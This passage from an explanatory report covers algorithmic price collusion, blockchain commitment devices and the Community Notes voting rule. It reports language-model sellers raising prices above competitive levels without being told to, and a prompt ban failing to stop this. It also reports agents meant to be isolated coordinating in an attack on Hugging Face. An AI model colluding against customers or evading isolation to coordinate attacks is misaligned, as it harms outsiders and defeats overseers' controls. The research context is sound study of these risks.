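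Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit in a single-period equilibrium and 100% is what a monopolist owning both sellers would earn. The programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on how they learned. With three or four sellers, the figure was lower but still substantial.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. But these programs had learned to punish a price cut for a while and then return gradually to the old price. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When Calvano and colleagues reduced *δ*, the weight the programs place on future profits, from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' gain over competitive profits fell from over 80% to 16% of the gap between competitive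 and monopoly profits. Both results fit the theory of repeated games.

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods of learning to settle, which is 97 years for a seller that changes its price every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a firm would still have to price almost at random for a long time.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to profit margins. No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

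*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists four signs of adoption: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests the software became widely available.

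Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins. For example, a new, ambitious manager might buy the software and raise prices for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but is unlikely to do so because of one station's manager. Using these predictions, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

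The effect was much weaker where a station had no local rival. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. This pattern is the best evidence that the software softened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have benefited stations with no rivals and lone adopters.

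In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that in markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the programs, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

The weakest step is inferring which stations adopted the software. An earlier draft used three signs of adoption instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. It still found that margins rose by 38% where there were two stations and both adopted, close to the final figure, so the main result does not seem to depend on the exact test. It is less certain that the programs learned to collude by themselves. Clark and Ershov note that nobody can observe whether competing stations bought the same software, and a shared vendor could coordinate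 its customers. A program written to match every price cut immediately would also make undercutting pointless, without having learned anything.

### Language models as sellers

A seller that uses a language model doesn't need a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Prices rose above the competitive level quickly and consistently. The researchers report the same pattern for GPT-5.2 in an August 2026 revision.

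Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. One version, which repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, produced profits close to a monopolist's. Another, which pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. A firm could therefore end up colluding because of an instruction that would pass legal review.

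Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause. The agents wrote themselves notes after each period, sometimes warning against price wars. The researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so what agents write about price wars affects what they charge. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so these warnings are probably only part of the explanation.

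Real competitors may use models from different developers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using a cheap model from each of four developers with reasoning at its lowest setting. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude reached 79% of the monopoly gain, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT reached none of it because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and too many customers stopped buying.

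Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Lee found no significant difference between the mixed markets as a group and the uniform ones, though markets with one seller per model were less collusive than the average uniform market. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling. In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and then earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. A regulator that blamed the first seller to raise its price would often pick the colluding seller that gained least.

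Telling agents not to collude may not help. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion between language models but a ban in the prompt did not. All of these studies used laboratory markets, and Lee did not test the strongest models available. Collusion is still a practical question, since several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, according to Fish and colleagues.

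### What the law prohibits

Competition law mostly targets agreements between competitors. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a firm does not break the law merely by adopting a program that then learns to keep prices high. American courts have been deciding the narrower question of whether competitors who use the same pricing software have in effect agreed on prices.

Two federal appeals courts have ruled differently in cases about the same software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a suit by guests of Las Vegas casino-hotels. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a suit over Atlantic City hotels. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, no federal appeals court had previously let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing get past a motion to dismiss.

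The guests in the second case allege that each hotel gave the software its current, non-public prices and occupancy, and that the software used rivals' data to recommend rates. They say that the hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations and that rates rose while occupancy fell. The Las Vegas complaint did not clearly allege any sharing of confidential data. Mondaq's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* notes that the Ninth Circuit said its analysis "might change" if the complaint had done so.

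The law remains unsettled. Martino, Weiss and colleagues, in *United States*, stress that the Third Circuit took the allegations as true and did not decide how the software works or whether anyone broke the law. Brenner's *From The Strip To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that the Las Vegas plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review their case. The Justice Department has pursued settlements with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions another proposed settlement that quarter. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* notes that these settlements treat training a model on rivals' data differently from using that data to generate live recommendations.

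The main legal test has thus become whether a pricing program pools confidential data, and the programs in the experiments would be lawful by that test. The only information they had about competitors was their public prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test a pricing program in simulated markets before a firm uses it, and flag it if it punishes price cuts. This might work for a program with fixed rules but would be less reliable for a language model, which may pass with one set of instructions and collude with another. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned firms in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

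### When cooperation harms outsiders

Collusion solves a cooperation problem for sellers but harms their customers. By the demand formula in Lee's market, if the four sellers move from the competitive price of 1.33 to the monopoly price of 2.05, their combined profit per potential customer rises by about 0.48. Customers lose about 0.66, because those who still buy pay more and the share who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%. Society as a whole is therefore about 0.18 worse off per potential customer.

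Dafoe and colleagues warned of this when they proposed Cooperative AI as a field. Agents that get better at cooperating can use the skill to exclude others, as criminals do when they build reputation systems for illegal markets. Many of the same abilities also help agents coerce others. For example, an agent that understands what another party wants can tell what would hurt it. Cooperation and coercion are hard to separate even in principle, because cooperation often depends on punishment, as it does among the pricing programs.

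Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect, and that gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They add that larger cooperative groups have historically tended to outlast smaller, parasitic ones. These arguments are weakest where only one side can cooperate. Four sellers with pricing software can coordinate far more easily than thousands of motorists each buying a tank of petrol. The remedy would be to give buyers agents that can also act together, or to stop the sellers' agents from doing so.

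Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether some tools favour cooperation over coercion, and suggest that contracts between several parties might do so more than one-sided commitments. That seems right for threats, since people wouldn't sign a contract that threatens them. But a contract doesn't protect people outside it, such as the customers harmed when several companies agree to form a cartel.

People sometimes disagree about whether a case of coordination is harmful. Legal 500 mentions a 2026 lawsuit challenging alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow the technology down. Supporters of a slowdown would call such coordination a solution to a dangerous race, while competition law may treat it as a restriction on output.

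Safety testing can also depend on agents not cooperating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated at scale in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July. Designers therefore sometimes need to prevent cooperation, and they cannot assume that agents will remain isolated.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

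Blockchains supply the binding commitments that the pricing programs lacked. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and none can alter alone. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger, which the network runs exactly as written. The two purchasing agents from the start of this report could each pay half the deposit into such a contract. The contract would pay the supplier if both halves arrived by noon and refund the money otherwise. The agents could then order together without having to trust each other or a court, and neither would risk being left with the whole order.

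In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) treat blockchain contracts as a test of the commitments that cooperative AI researchers often take for granted. They put the sums at stake at between several million and billions of dollars. The contracts generally do what their code requires, but a block producer decides the order in which the network carries out transactions. The block producer can see what others are about to do and act first. The profit available from doing so is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

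Suppose a contract holds 1,000 dollars and 1,000 tokens and trades one for the other, setting the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A buyer's agent that spends 100 dollars gets 90.9 tokens. But a block producer that sees the order before it executes can spend 100 dollars first, which raises the price. The buyer then gets only 75.8 tokens, and the block producer sells its 90.9 tokens back for 118 dollars. It makes 18 dollars at the buyer's expense, even though every trade follows the contract's rules.

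The buyer could set the contract to cancel the trade if it yields fewer than 90 tokens. This limits the loss, but ordinary price movements can also cancel the trade. Sun and colleagues compare the block producer to a mediator that plays for its own benefit, or to an auctioneer that invents a bid after seeing everyone else's. The block producer can also simulate the other agents as often as it likes, while they cannot simulate it, and it uses this advantage to take money from them.

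A designer can also try to bind the block producer. One approach uses cryptography to prove that a computation followed the agreed rules. In 2023 this was feasible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it made them 10 to 20 times slower. Most deployed systems instead watch for cheating and penalise it afterwards. That works only if the penalty exceeds the possible gain. Losing a deposit of 50,000 dollars will not deter a cheat who stands to make 20 million. Sun and colleagues report that attackers have exploited this kind of imbalance to cause a loss of 20 million dollars.

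Even a perfectly enforced contract depends on the information it receives. The ledger records whether both deposits arrived, but not whether the supplier delivered sound parts. Somebody must report that, and the report can be false or bought. Sun and colleagues also expect attackers to block other agents' messages, so that a contract never receives a rival offer. CoopEval's contracts and mediators faced none of these attacks, which is a reason to treat their high scores as an upper limit.

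### A vote that discounts one-sided support

Community Notes, which adds explanatory notes to posts on X, uses a voting rule in a setting where many participants want to win. Users write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide what everyone sees. To find notes that appeal to both camps, the rule predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

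The software estimates all these values from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If only one camp supports a note, the software attributes that support to the note's slant, not its helpfulness. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 to another, with a viewpoint of −1. Note A has the support of 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second, while note B has the support of 70% of each. A has more support overall, with 74% compared with 70%. If we leave out the first two terms of the formula, A's helpfulness plus its slant must equal 0.9, and its helpfulness minus its slant must equal 0.1, so its helpfulness is 0.5 and its slant is 0.4. B has a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks above A.

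Fake accounts can still manipulate the result under this rule, but they need a convincing rating history. If A's supporters add 20 fake accounts to their own camp, A's helpfulness rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. If those accounts first rate other notes the way the opposing camp does, and then approve A, its helpfulness rises to about 0.73 and A beats B. The need to build such a history is a useful obstacle to people, but much less of one to software agents, which can rate thousands of notes in any style.

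Even when everyone is honest, X may not show an accurate Community Note if one camp rejects it. The designers chose agreement across camps over both majority support and accuracy, and no theorem proves that this is the right choice.

### Which obstacles mattered

Private information was hardly an obstacle to coordination among the German petrol stations, because the law made every price public. Germany had introduced that rule partly out of concern about tacit collusion, but it also let the stations' pricing programs see all their competitors' prices. The commitment problem did prevent coordination until every station in a market had suitable software, after which repeated contact seems to have overcome it without a contract. The Atlantic City complaint alleges that a shared vendor overcame both obstacles by pooling the hotels' private information and making it awkward for them to depart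 from its prices.

On blockchains, traders can bind themselves to each other but cannot bind the party that orders their transactions, so the commitment problem has shifted to that party. Community Notes directly faces the problem of combining preferences, and its designers dealt with it by deciding which kind of support should count. Its main weakness is that one person can easily appear as many people.

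The GPT sellers that set prices above the monopoly level played badly, and none of the three obstacles explains this. The obstacles also do not explain the motorists' losses, because the motorists were not among the parties whose programs learned to cooperate.
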